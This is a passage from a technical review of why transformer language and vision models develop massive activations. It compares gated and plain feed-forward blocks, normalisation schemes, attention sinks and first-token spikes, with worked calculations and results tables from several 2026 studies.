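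In a standard vision transformer and in DINOv3, a model trained on unlabelled images, the largest values in the feed-forward block's real output often coincided with the largest values in the output of its two matrices alone. A second test scaled every down-projection row to length 1 and measured its cosine with each direction $u_i$ of the up-projection. In layers 4, 5 and 6 of the standard model, where outliers are common, a few directions aligned far more closely with some row than the rest did. Long rows cannot explain this, because all rows had the same length in the test.

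Tong and colleagues next removed the most strongly aligned directions one after another by setting their singular values to zero, without retraining the model. Removing one or two substantially reduced the largest activation. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, and it improved when the model used 4-bit numbers. This shows that the aligned directions help cause the outliers and that the model hardly needs those directions. They did not report removing equally strong directions without the alignment, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of alignment from that of strength.

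Their training method discourages alignment throughout training. For a pair of consecutive matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, it reduces the size of the product $W_2W_1$ by shrinking the second matrix at each step:

$$W_2 \leftarrow W_2 - \eta\,\lambda\,W_2 W_1 W_1^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The update shrinks the rows of $W_2$ most along the directions that $W_1$ amplifies most. Tong and colleagues reduced ordinary weight decay by a matching amount, which kept the overall size of the weights about the same. The table shows the largest value in the output of any transformer layer.

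| Model | Ordinary training | With Colinearity Decay |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 32.7 | 26.6 |
| ViT-S | 155.5 | 100.1 |
| ViT-B | 250.6 | 162.4 |
| Swin-T | 498.3 | 139.9 |

The maximum fell in all four models, and accuracy rose slightly. Tong and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B in a shorter run, where the maximum was 552 with the method and 1,681 without it.

In ViT-B, most of the reduction came from applying the method to the two projections of each MLP block and to the value and output matrices of each attention block. Applying it only to these pairs lowered the maximum to 167, while applying it only to the normalisation gains and the matrices after them lowered it to 236. No run treated the MLP pair alone, so some of the effect may come from attention.

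A one-third reduction also leaves much of the maximum unexplained. Doubling the method's strength in ViT-B raised the reduced maximum slightly, to 172. Tong and colleagues name attention, the residual sum and normalisation as other possible sources of outliers. They also trained two GPT-2 models with the method but reported only the models' prediction error, so the method's effect on massive activations in language models remains untested.

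### The same token in a plain and a gated block

Gated and plain MLP blocks both need a token that aligns with a trigger direction, but they amplify that token differently. Suppose a model has 4,096 channels and a normalised input has length 64. Suppose also that a token has a cosine of 0.5 with the trigger direction, and that the relevant weight rows all have length 1 and point exactly in that direction.

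In the plain block, one neuron computes 64 × 0.5 = 32, and ReLU or GELU passes this on unchanged. In the gated block, the gate and up rows both give 32, and the neuron multiplies them to get about 1,024. The next table repeats the calculation for other angles and adds squared ReLU.

| Cosine with trigger direction | Plain, ReLU | Plain, squared ReLU | Gated, SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
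| 0.5 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| 1/64 (typical of a random direction) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

For a token in a random direction, the three designs produce about the same value. The gated block and squared ReLU produce larger values than the ReLU neuron only when the token aligns with the trigger, which also makes them more selective. When a token's cosine with the trigger is 0.5, the ReLU neuron's output is 32 times as large as for a random token, while squared ReLU's is about 1,000 times as large.

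At a cosine of 0.5, the plain block's weights must contribute another factor of 32. A single up-projection row could have 32 times the norm, or 32 neurons could share the trigger direction and add their outputs in the same channel. A combination of larger row norms, larger down-projection weights and more neurons can also produce this factor.

Suppose the block has to add 2,000 to a spike channel. One gated neuron can do it with gate and up rows of length 1.25 and a down-projection weight of 1.25:

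$$(1.25\times 32)\times(1.25\times 32)\times 1.25 = 2{,}000$$

A plain neuron with an up row of length 1.25 and a down-projection weight of 1.25 adds 1.25 × 32 × 1.25 = 50, so it takes 40 such neurons to reach 2,000.

Each plain neuron outputs 40 to the down-projection, while the gated neuron outputs 1,600. This is consistent with the ungated models that Yang, Kim and Kim studied, which had very large hidden states but no spikes in the input to the down-projection.

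The forty neurons also show the collinearity that *TWEO* describes. Forty parallel rows of length 1.25 give the up-projection a singular value of 1.25 × √40, or about 7.9, if no other row points that way. The forty down-projection weights have a combined component of 7.9 along the matching direction $u_i$, and 7.9 × 7.9 × 32 is again 2,000. The two factors were larger in *TWEO*'s vision transformer, at 18.2 and 9.2, so trained plain blocks can amplify this much.

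### Why GELU ends near SwiGLU

With unit weights, the gated block's output in this example is 32 times as large as the plain block's. Yet when Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) trained both designs, the largest activations were 3,818 with the gated block (SwiGLU) and 3,369 with the plain one (GELU). They do not explain why the values are so close.

One likely reason is that training adjusts the weights. With the weights in the example, a plain block would need about 67 neurons to reach 3,369, which is less than 1% of a block with 11,008 neurons, the inner width of the SwiGLU baseline. Training can therefore compensate for the missing multiplication with little effect on the rest of the block.

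Another possible reason is that making a spike larger stops being useful at about the same point in both designs. With 4,096 channels, RMSNorm turns a single dominant entry into about 64, whether it was 2,000 or 4,000, so later blocks receive nearly the same input whichever kind of block produced the spike. Shangwen Sun et al. argue that once a spike dominates the normalised vector, further growth contributes little to attention sinks.

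Saturation does not determine the exact size of a massive activation, though. The SwiGLU baseline's maximum varied widely with the training settings, so the two values may be close partly by coincidence.

Plain blocks can also produce activations much larger than 3,369. *TWEO* reports peaks of 24,563, 32,361 and 32,889 during the training of three GPT-2 models with 350 million to 1.6 billion parameters, all with plain GELU blocks. Unstable training may explain part of their size, since the ordinary models collapsed in 8-bit training and it is unclear whether the peaks come from those runs or from stable 16-bit ones. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that plain blocks are limited to low peaks.

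Counting the neurons that contribute to the spike in the GELU model would test whether many neurons together replace the gate's multiplication. A few dozen or more would support this explanation. If the spike came from only one or two neurons whose weight rows have very large norms, that would mean training had made up for the missing multiplication with larger weights instead.

### Linear layers and attention without an MLP block

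Shangwen Sun et al. attribute the much smaller maxima of their linear and attention-only models (688 and 637) to gradual accumulation over many layers. If the contributions within each model were equal, each of the 32 linear layers would add about 21.5 and each of the 64 attention blocks in the attention-only model about 10.

A linear layer could in principle produce a massive activation in one step, but it would need extreme weights. It has only one matrix, so at a cosine of 0.5 it needs a row of length 62.5 to add 2,000. Weight decay makes such a row hard to maintain because it shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. The sum of the squared weights is a rough measure of this difficulty. The table compares the smallest sum that can add 2,000 in one layer with the smallest that can add it in 32 equal steps, for a token that keeps the same cosine of 0.5.

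| Block | Cost in one step | Cost in 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear layer | 3,906 | 122 |
| Plain MLP | 125 | 125 |
| Gated MLP | 4.7 | 14.9 |

For a linear layer, spreading the growth of a massive activation across layers makes the sum of squared weights 32 times smaller, because doubling a row's length quadruples its contribution to that sum. In the gated block, three sets of weights multiply each other, so the sum is smaller when one layer produces the whole activation. For the plain block, the sum is the same either way. This fits the mixed evidence on plain models, since Shangwen Sun et al. describe single-step growth with GELU, while OPT and Phi-2 build up their massive activations over many layers. The calculation ignores everything else that training has to balance, so it can only suggest why the designs differ.

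A linear layer also has no cutoff. It responds to every token in proportion to the token's alignment with the trigger direction, so a large spike in one token disturbs all the others. With a typical random cosine of 1/64, an ordinary token would receive about 62 in the same channel, positive or negative, whenever the spike token received 2,000. A neuron with ReLU or GELU can combine the trigger direction with a negative contribution that most tokens share, so that only a strongly aligned token makes it fire.

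Attention has a different difficulty, which is confining the spike to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies a fixed linear map to it, the value matrix followed by the output matrix. These two matrices can amplify a direction as strongly as the two projections of a plain MLP block without its activation function. But later tokens that attend to the first token receive the same output, scaled by their attention weight. If one head wrote 2,000 into the first token, a later token with 30% of its attention on the first token in that head would receive 600 from it. The spike would stay confined to the first token only if later tokens had little attention weight on it in that head.

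These constraints make a large one-step spike difficult or disruptive, but still possible. Shangwen Sun et al. report only the overall maxima for the linear and attention-only models. The size of each layer's contribution would show whether the growth is as gradual as they describe.

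## How normalisation changes the size of spikes

When Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) replaced SwiGLU with GELU in their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell by 12%. When they kept SwiGLU and added one normalisation step to each block, it fell by 86%. In this setup, the size of massive activations depends much more on normalisation than on the gate.

Normalisation before a block shrinks large values to a size that the block can handle. Normalisation after a block limits how much the block can add to the hidden state. The learned gain in a normalisation step can also help create a massive activation by enlarging some channels before they enter the block.

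### Normalising a block's input

Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, one with a value of 2,000 and the rest with values of 1 or −1. With a gain of 1, RMSNorm turns the 2,000 into 64 and the other values into about 0.03 or −0.03, so the other 4,095 channels contribute very little to the next block's input.

This makes different spike tokens nearly identical. If a second token has the same spike of 2,000 but unrelated values of 1 and −1 elsewhere, the cosine between the two tokens is about 0.999. It would be close to 0 without the spike. The next table repeats the calculation for other spike sizes.

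| Spike in the hidden state | Spike after RMSNorm | Other channels after RMSNorm | Cosine between two spike tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 53.9 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 63.5 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 64.0 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 20,000 | 64.0 | 0.003 | 0.99999 |

Once a spike exceeds about 500, further growth hardly changes the block's input. This is consistent with results from the model that Shangwen Sun et al. trained without weight decay. Its largest activation was three times the baseline's, but it had fewer attention sinks (a sink ratio of 33.8% instead of 46.0%) and a slightly higher perplexity.

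Trained models show the same convergence. In Llama 2 7B, Shangwen Sun et al. found that spike tokens point in different directions before the step-up block and in almost the same direction after it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first token of texts from several tasks in Qwen3-4B. Once the massive activation had appeared, the token's direction was nearly the same for every text, and its length stayed stable through the middle layers. Qwen3-4B does not put a BOS token before the text, so the first token varies and the shared direction cannot come from a fixed embedding.

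Attention heads can easily target a near-constant vector. A head computes a token's key by multiplying the token's normalised vector by the head's key matrix. For a spike token, only the few rows of that matrix for the spike channels matter. Shangwen Sun et al. found that the resulting keys typically occupy only one or two of the head's 128 dimensions. If a head's queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, the head attends to the spike token whatever the text contains.

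Input normalisation also prevents amplification from compounding between layers. Shvetsov and colleagues trained a five-layer perceptron to sort small photographs into ten classes. With squared ReLU and no normalisation, its accuracy was 10.0%, no better than guessing. RMSNorm raised it to 48.0% and LayerNorm to 45.3%. With ordinary ReLU, the network reached 46.6% without any normalisation. Squared ReLU probably fails without normalisation because five rounds of squaring turn a doubling of the input into a factor of $2^{32}$, or about 4 billion.

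### The learned gain

Without the gain, RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, $\sqrt{d}$. Any difference in length after normalisation therefore comes from the gain, which multiplies each channel by its own learned number. A token's vector ends up longer than others if its large values are in channels with large gains.

Suppose that ten of 4,096 channels have a gain of 10 and the rest have a gain of 1. A token that is equally large in all channels has a length of about 71 after normalisation. A token with half of its squared length in those ten channels has a length of about 455, more than six times as long.

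Shi and colleagues found this kind of amplification in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the normalisation step in front of the feed-forward block gives the first token and the other tokens similar lengths. At layer 7, where the massive activation appears, this step makes the first token much longer than the rest. The step-up blocks of Qwen3 8B and 14B are in the same layer.

To test whether large gains were responsible, Shi and colleagues selected the channels with the largest gains and calculated how much of each token's squared length they contained after normalisation:

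$$\text{share}_t=\frac{\sum_{k\in K}\hat h_{t,k}^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\hat h_{t,k}^2}$$

Here $\hat h_t$ is the normalised vector of token $t$, and $K$ is the set of selected channels. At layer 7, the first token's share was well above the average for the other tokens. The same gains apply to every token, so the difference must come from the first token's values, which are larger in those channels.

The feed-forward block then amplifies the token further. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly each token's values concentrate in a few coordinates after each of the three projections. For all three, the gap between the first token and the others was largest at layer 7. They conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activation and that the preceding normalisation regulates the activation's size.

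The gain has a larger effect in a gated block because it scales the inputs of both the gate and the up-projection. If one channel dominates both projections, a gain of 10 in that channel multiplies their product by 100, whereas the same gain multiplies a neuron's value in a plain ReLU block by only 10. Qwen3-4B is gated, so its large response to the gain may not occur in models with plain blocks.

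Shi and colleagues also changed how the massive activation enters the attention blocks. From layer 7 onward, they masked channels with large gains in the attention input. This weakened the attention sinks without removing them. In an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five tests rose from 64.4% to 64.9% without further training. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the model does not need its sinks at full strength.

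### Normalising a block's output

Pre-norm puts no limit on what a block can add to the hidden state. The sandwich norm adds a second normalisation step between the block and the sum:

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big)$$

With 4,096 channels and a gain of 1, a block can then add at most 64 to any channel. This largely removes the advantage of a gated block. A gated block may still produce 2,000 where a plain block with the same weights produces 60, but the second normalisation step rescales both outputs to the same length. The size of the spike then depends on how strongly the output is concentrated in one channel.

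Shangwen Sun et al. trained a model with the sandwich norm and two other variants, keeping the rest of the baseline setup fixed.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

None of the variants increased perplexity, so these models did not need activations in the thousands to predict text well. The differences in perplexity are small, however, and come from single runs.

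The sandwich norm limits each block's output but not the sum of the outputs. With a gain of 1, at least nine blocks must contribute for a channel to reach 520. The model's 64 blocks could in principle add 4,096 to one channel, which is more than the baseline's maximum, but only if every block put its entire output into that channel. Training is unlikely to produce this. A larger gain raises the limit in proportion.

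The sum can also be limited directly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, replace addition with a weighted average of the old hidden state and the block's output. They use several parallel hidden states, but the principle is clear from one:

$$h_{i+1}=(1-g)\,h_i+g\,F_i,\qquad 0<g<1$$

This gate controls the residual connection and is unrelated to the gate in SwiGLU. The new hidden state is an average of two vectors, so it cannot be longer than the longer one. Adding the outputs of ten blocks, each of length 100, could produce a vector of length 1,000, but averaging them could produce one of length 100 at most.

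Averaging still allows one block to write a very large value, but it makes the value harder to create and to keep. With $g=0.05$, a block would have to output 40,000 to raise a channel from zero to 2,000. Over the next thirty blocks, the 2,000 would shrink to about 430 unless those blocks renewed it. Zheng and colleagues use "massive activation" to mean general growth of the hidden state, and they measured the overall size of block outputs, so their experiments do not show what happens to individual spike channels.

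### Query-key norm

The third model in the table keeps the second normalisation step but changes the first. It normalises only the queries and keys, so the value projection and the feed-forward block receive the hidden state at its full size. The largest activation fell from 520 to 92. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 have a similar design.

Shangwen Sun et al. take this as confirmation that models produce massive activations mainly to influence the queries and keys. But the query-key norm would not stop a massive activation from influencing them. If one channel has a value of 2,000, the token's key is roughly 2,000 times one row of the key matrix. Normalising the key removes the factor of 2,000 but keeps the row's direction, so all tokens that spike in that channel still have nearly the same key.

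A different explanation is that massive activations become disruptive when nothing shrinks them before they enter the other parts of a block. With input normalisation, the value projection receives at most 64 from a spike channel. Without it, the projection receives the full 2,000, and every token that attends to the spike token receives part of the result. The feed-forward block would also receive the full value, and a SwiGLU block can square it. Training would then tend to keep the hidden state small. The experiment changes the input norm and the query-key norm together, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Testing a model with the sandwich norm on every block and an additional query-key norm would help separate them.

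### Gemma 3 and OLMo-2

Two released model families provide evidence on whether normalising block outputs keeps massive activations small. Gemma 3 normalises both the input and the output of its blocks, yet its activations exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit format float16. Owen and colleagues recount that this produced infinite values during use and invalid gradients during fine-tuning. An earlier investigation traced the problem to successive normalisation steps, where the output norm produced extremely large values.

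The learned gain can explain how a normalisation step does this. In a model with 4,096 channels and 100 blocks, slightly larger than Gemma-3-12B in both respects, an activation in one channel could reach at most 6,400 if every output gain were 1. For the activation to exceed 65,536, the gains for that channel would have to average more than 10. An output norm therefore limits massive activations only as long as its gain stays small, and the usual formula does not limit the gain.

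Output normalisation may also affect how massive activations develop from layer to layer. In most pre-norm models, they appear early and then stay nearly constant. Owen and colleagues found that massive activations instead keep growing with depth in Gemma-2-2B and three Gemma-3 models, which all have both normalisation steps. Repeated additions of limited size would produce this growth. The paper does not report it for Gemma-2-9B, so the design may not always have this effect.

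OLMo-2-7B also has output norms, but Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it. Unlike Gemma 3, it does not normalise the inputs to its blocks. The next table compares the designs. "Yes" under input norm means that the whole block receives a normalised vector.

| Model | Input norm | Output norm | Query-key norm | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Shangwen Sun et al. | yes | no | no | 3,818 |
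| Qwen3 | yes | no | yes | massive |
| Sandwich norm | yes | yes | no | 520 |
| Gemma 3 | yes | yes | yes | above 65,536 |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | no | yes | yes | 92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | no | yes | yes | not massive |

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 both have massive activations, so a query-key norm does not prevent them, even together with an output norm. The two designs without massive activations both lack an input norm. This supports the idea that models can work with massive activations because input normalisation makes them harmless to later blocks. But two cases are not enough to establish it, and OLMo-2 also differs from Gemma 3 in its training data and other choices.

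### DynamicTanh and weight rescaling

DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that acts on each channel separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h)_k=g_k\tanh(\alpha h_k)+b_k$$

The number $\alpha$, the gain $g_k$ and the bias $b_k$ are all learned. The function tanh leaves small values roughly unchanged and limits large ones to between −1 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, a gain of 1 and no bias, a channel value of 2,000 becomes 1 and a value of 1 becomes 0.76. Under RMSNorm, the same two values became 64 and 0.03.

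With DynamicTanh, raising one channel from 5 to 2,000 barely changes that channel's output and leaves all the others unchanged. Shangwen Sun et al. argue that this is why massive activations do not form with DynamicTanh, since it cannot turn them into sparse, nearly constant vectors.

Owen and colleagues got a similar result in their one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They also combined DynamicTanh with the weight rescaling they had tested on its own. The accuracy in the table is an average over seven tests of reasoning and question answering.

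| Version | Largest activation | Median | Ratio (calculated) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Rescaled weights | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Both | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |
| Rescaled weights, extra key and value | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |

DynamicTanh reduced both the largest activation and its ratio to the median. Rescaling alone lowered the ratio much less. Adding the extra key and value to it reduced the largest activation further and raised the median, which brought the ratio down to 226.

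Shrinking the massive activations did not by itself make the model more accurate. Accuracy was highest with rescaled weights alone, where the ratio still exceeded 1,000, and slightly below the original level with DynamicTanh alone. Rescaling probably improves accuracy in some other way.

The DynamicTanh model differed from the original in two other ways. Owen and colleagues enlarged its token embeddings, as the inventors of DynamicTanh recommend, and started training from more widely spread weights (a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.006) because other values gave far worse accuracy. These changes could account for some of the difference in spike size. However, Shangwen Sun et al. also saw a steep drop with DynamicTanh in a larger model trained on different data.

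### Centring in GPT-nano

Shvetsov and colleagues compared types of normalisation in GPT-nano. One type was LayerNorm, and another subtracts a chosen percentile $Q(q)$ instead of the mean:

$$\hat h_k=\frac{h_k-Q(q)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the channels, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both types reduced the spikes at the input of the down-projection but did not remove them. The inputs to the up-projection were also smaller.

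LayerNorm and RMSNorm both turn a single entry of 2,000 into about 64, so centring (subtracting the mean) does not directly shrink a spike. The smaller spikes in GPT-nano must therefore result from how centring changes training. Shvetsov and colleagues suggest that centring weakens an interaction between the normalisation, the activation function and the negative weight drift.

Their comparison pools runs that also differ in activation function and in the share of activations kept, so some of the reduction may come from those differences. It also covers only spikes inside the feed-forward block. If centring also reduces massive activations, comparing gated models that use RMSNorm with plain models that use LayerNorm would overstate the effect of the gate.

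### Attention sinks without massive activations

In a pre-norm model, massive activations help create attention sinks by giving spike tokens nearly constant keys. The normalisation experiments show that sinks can also form without them. The sink ratio was 42.0% in the model whose largest activation was only 92, and it rose to 61.0% with DynamicTanh.

The sandwich norm alone is weaker evidence. If the other channels are near 1, a spike of 520 still dominates the normalised vector, so sinks in that model could depend on the same mechanism as in the baseline. DynamicTanh cannot suppress the other channels, so it rules out this mechanism. Shangwen Sun et al. report that the model with DynamicTanh still uses the first token as a stable reference point, but do not identify how.

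Owen and colleagues likewise found that attention remained concentrated with DynamicTanh, though less than in the unmodified model. They take this as a challenge to the view of Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) that normalisation gives spike tokens their distinctive keys and values. The result shows that a model can form sinks without normalisation, but ordinary models may still form them through normalisation because it is available.

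*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) proposes that sinks and massive activations both limit the mixing of information between tokens, but between different tokens. For a token that attends to a sink $s$, the output of an attention head is

$$o=p_s v_s+\sum_{i\neq s}p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is that token's value vector. If the sink receives 90% of the attention, all the other tokens together receive 10%, so ordinary tokens mix very little. But the term $p_s v_s$ can still carry information from the sink into every token that attends to it. On this theory, massive activations limit that second kind of mixing.

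The two functions are separable, so a model can lose its massive activations and keep its sinks. The theory applies this reasoning to normalisation, extra keys and values, and gates in the attention block. An intervention supports the theory. Setting the sink token's value vector, $v_s$, to zero restored attention sinks even without any massive activations. A token can then give the sink most of its attention and receive nothing from it, so no massive activation is needed to suppress the sink's contribution.

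Extra keys and values fit the theory only in some models. In GPT-2, they greatly reduced the massive activations, and Owen and colleagues found that much of the attention went to the extra key instead. In their LLaMA model, attention concentrated on the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the BOS token, whose massive activation remained. Gated attention is also a difficult case. Shangwen Sun et al. tested input-dependent gates for each head or channel, and these removed most of the sinks along with the massive activations.

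## Whether spikes come from the weights or from the input

A single block can add thousands to one channel of the hidden state, but only for a few tokens in a text. An explanation of massive activations therefore has to cover both why the block can amplify so strongly and why a particular token triggers it. Researchers who call massive activations an artefact of the weights mostly have evidence about the amplification, but deciding whether the input also matters requires evidence about the tokens.

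### Capacity and trigger

Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) distinguish a block's capacity to amplify from the alignment that a token needs to use it. Their formula for a gated block has a factor for each:

$$F(h)_k \approx \underbrace{\lambda_k\, d}_{\text{capacity}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\cos^2\theta}_{\text{trigger}}$$

After training, only the angle $\theta$ differs between tokens. The capacity sets the upper limit, so with 4,096 channels and an eigenvalue of 0.01, even a perfectly aligned token receives a value of only 41.

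An outlier in a plain block can also be split into a factor from the weights and a factor from the token's alignment. *TWEO* analyses an outlier of 880, in which the weights contributed a factor of about 167 and alignment a factor of about 5.6, before GELU slightly reduced the product. For a random direction, the alignment factor would typically be about 1 (before the learned gain and bias), so alignment made the outlier five to six times larger.

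A block's capacity to produce a spike depends only on its weights. Whether a token triggers the spike depends on both the text and the earlier weights, because the token's vector has already passed through the learned embedding table and earlier blocks. The vector may align with the trigger direction because of the token's content, or because the earlier weights move almost any token's vector toward that direction.

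### Noise in place of text

*TWEO* describes extreme outliers as "data-independent" and argues against explanations based on frequent or special tokens. Its main evidence is a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small gated language model.

| Weights | Input | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Real text | Above 1,000 in most layers |
| Random | Real text | Below 10 |
| Trained | Gaussian noise | Extreme outliers persist |

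Models with random weights do not produce spikes on real text, which is convincing evidence that training is necessary. This result does not show that the input is irrelevant, though, because an untrained model lacks both the strong amplification and the trained early blocks that could steer a token towards a trigger.

Noise vectors can produce spikes even though they contain no words, word frequencies or punctuation, so at least some spikes don't require any of these. But those spikes may still depend on position. A sequence of noise vectors has a first position, and if almost any vector spikes there, noise will too, even if it never spikes elsewhere. The largest value in a layer can't rule this out because it doesn't show which position produced it.

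In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tested other positions in vision-language models, which process image patches as tokens alongside text. Replacing the image tokens with Gaussian noise or zero vectors caused no spikes, so the trained weights do not amplify noise wherever it occurs.

*TWEO* also cites vision transformers, which develop extreme outliers even though image patches have no counterpart to frequent special tokens. This rules out such tokens as a universal cause, but some patches could still be special in another way.

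*TWEO* acknowledges that the input has to align with the weights and that properties of the data may amplify outliers. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that spikes need trained weights but do not always need meaningful input.

### Random vectors in a single block

Mao and colleagues removed the influence of position by testing the step-up block of LLaMA-3.2-1B on its own. They drew the 2,048 channel values of an input vector from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones, and gave each a random sign. They then swapped the largest value into channel 894, the gating channel they had found in real inputs.

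The block's output contained massive activations when the largest input value was in channel 894, but not when it was in channel 0 or channel 1742. The input vectors had no meaning and no position in a text, so the trained block itself must distinguish channel 894 from the other two.

They repeated the experiment with distributions that produce more or less extreme values. The largest output rose from about 40 to about 400 as the largest input grew. The exact sizes are hard to interpret because the largest of 2,048 draws from the most extreme distribution is typically about 3,000. The block would turn an input that large into an output far above 400, so they probably rescaled the vectors first.

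The vectors were random except that the swap put each one's largest value in channel 894. Without the swap, the largest value would fall there in only one of every 2,048 vectors on average. The experiment shows that the weights determine which inputs set off a spike, but it doesn't show that most inputs do.

A large value in channel 894 is enough to set off the spike, but other channels may be able to do so too. When Mao and colleagues lowered channel 894 in real sentences, the attention sink remained even at zero.

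### Weight outliers and super weights

The weights also show where the spikes will appear. An and colleagues looked for extreme entries in the weight matrices of LLaMA2-7B by dividing the largest entry in each column by the column's mean. The outliers were concentrated in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two layers. These include the layers where Shangwen Sun et al. found the step-up and step-down blocks.

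In every case, the weight outliers were in the same channels as the massive activations, such as 1415 and 2533, and in the same neurons as the down-projection input spikes. The extreme weights therefore connect the spiking neurons to the channels with massive activations.

This agreement explains why the same channels spike in every text, but not why only some tokens spike, because every token passes through the same down-projection.

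A match between weights and activations also does not establish which causes which, so changing the weights is a better test. Shangwen Sun et al. cite Yu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term "super weight", for evidence that highly aligned weights can induce massive activations. They also cite work on "massive weights", in which disturbing a small set of weights made the model's performance collapse.

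A collapse in performance does not by itself show that the spikes disappeared. Tong and colleagues provide more direct evidence from vision transformers with plain blocks, where removing one or two aligned directions from the weights substantially reduced the largest activation.

### Almost every token spikes in the first position

To separate the effect of a token's identity from that of its position, Shangwen Sun et al. put each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position (position 0) and checked whether it developed a massive activation.

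| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens that spike | Share | Exceptions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% | 112 |

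The test needs only one run per vocabulary item to cover every text that could follow that item, because later tokens cannot change the first token's hidden state.

The same tokens rarely spike in later positions, although Shangwen Sun et al. do not give a rate.

The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings remain close to their initial random values, probably because training seldom updated them. The number of exceptions is almost the same for two models of the same generation but differs greatly between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whose vocabularies are nearly the same size. This could be because these characters appeared more often in one generation's training data than in the other's.

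The result does not hold for every gated model. The older Gemma models that Owen and colleagues tested spike only when the first token is BOS, so in those models the token's identity matters as well as its position.

### Why the first position is special

Because the first token can attend only to itself, an attention block applies a fixed linear map to it. With $V_i$ and $O_i$ as the value and output matrices of head $i$, the block's output is

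$$\sum_i O_i V_i\,\mathrm{Norm}(h) = M\,\mathrm{Norm}(h), \qquad M=\sum_i O_i V_i$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on the model's weights. For a later token, each head mixes the vectors of several tokens, with attention weights that depend on the text. Shangwen Sun et al. conclude that the fixed map in the early attention blocks steers the first token towards the trigger direction of the step-up block.

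On this account, the first token spikes because it attends only to itself, not because of its position number. If so, a token in the middle of a text should also spike when it is blocked from attending to all earlier tokens. GPT-2 may work somewhat differently, because it adds a learned position vector to each token, which marks the first position directly.

However, a fixed map does not necessarily give every token the same direction. If $M$ sends one vector towards the trigger, it sends the opposite vector away from the trigger. Feed-forward blocks before the step-up block may help align the vectors. These blocks are not linear, so they could turn quite different vectors in a common direction. Llama 2 7B has one such block, and Qwen3 8B has six.

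An experiment by Ngnawé and colleagues suggests that the vector's length matters too. They placed a single vector in the first position and varied its length and direction. In every direction they tested, a short enough vector set off the spike, even when it matched no token in the vocabulary.

Pre-norm probably explains this. The attention block receives a normalised vector, so the size of its output hardly depends on the vector's original length. If the output has a length of 10, adding it to a vector of length 1 gives a sum that points within about 6 degrees of the output, while adding it to a vector of length 100 gives a sum within about 6 degrees of the original vector. Early blocks can therefore redirect a short vector much more easily than a long one.

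The few tokens that did not spike in the vocabulary test may not fit this explanation. If their barely trained embeddings are short, they should spike as readily as any other short vector. Measuring the embeddings' lengths would show whether these tokens conflict with the explanation or fail to spike because their embeddings are longer than expected.

### Delimiters

Full stops and line breaks can spike later in a text, where they have earlier tokens to attend to. Shangwen Sun et al. argue that in early attention heads these delimiters still attend mostly to themselves, whatever text comes before them. This is because their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned gain of RMSNorm, which makes them unusually long after normalisation. A delimiter therefore passes through nearly the same linear map as a first token and ends up near the same trigger direction.

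This explains how a delimiter could act like a first token, but not why it usually does so only the first time it appears, a pattern that both Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) and Yang and colleagues observed.

If delimiters attended to themselves regardless of the preceding text, a second full stop should spike like the first, because both have the same embedding and pass through the same gain and attention matrices. The second does not spike, so the earlier tokens must make a difference somewhere before the step-up block. Comparing the attention weights of the two full stops in these early layers would help show where.

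Delimiters are also clearer evidence for the role of content than first tokens are. An ordinary word in the same later position usually does not spike, so the spike must depend on the token's identity.

### Image tokens in vision-language models

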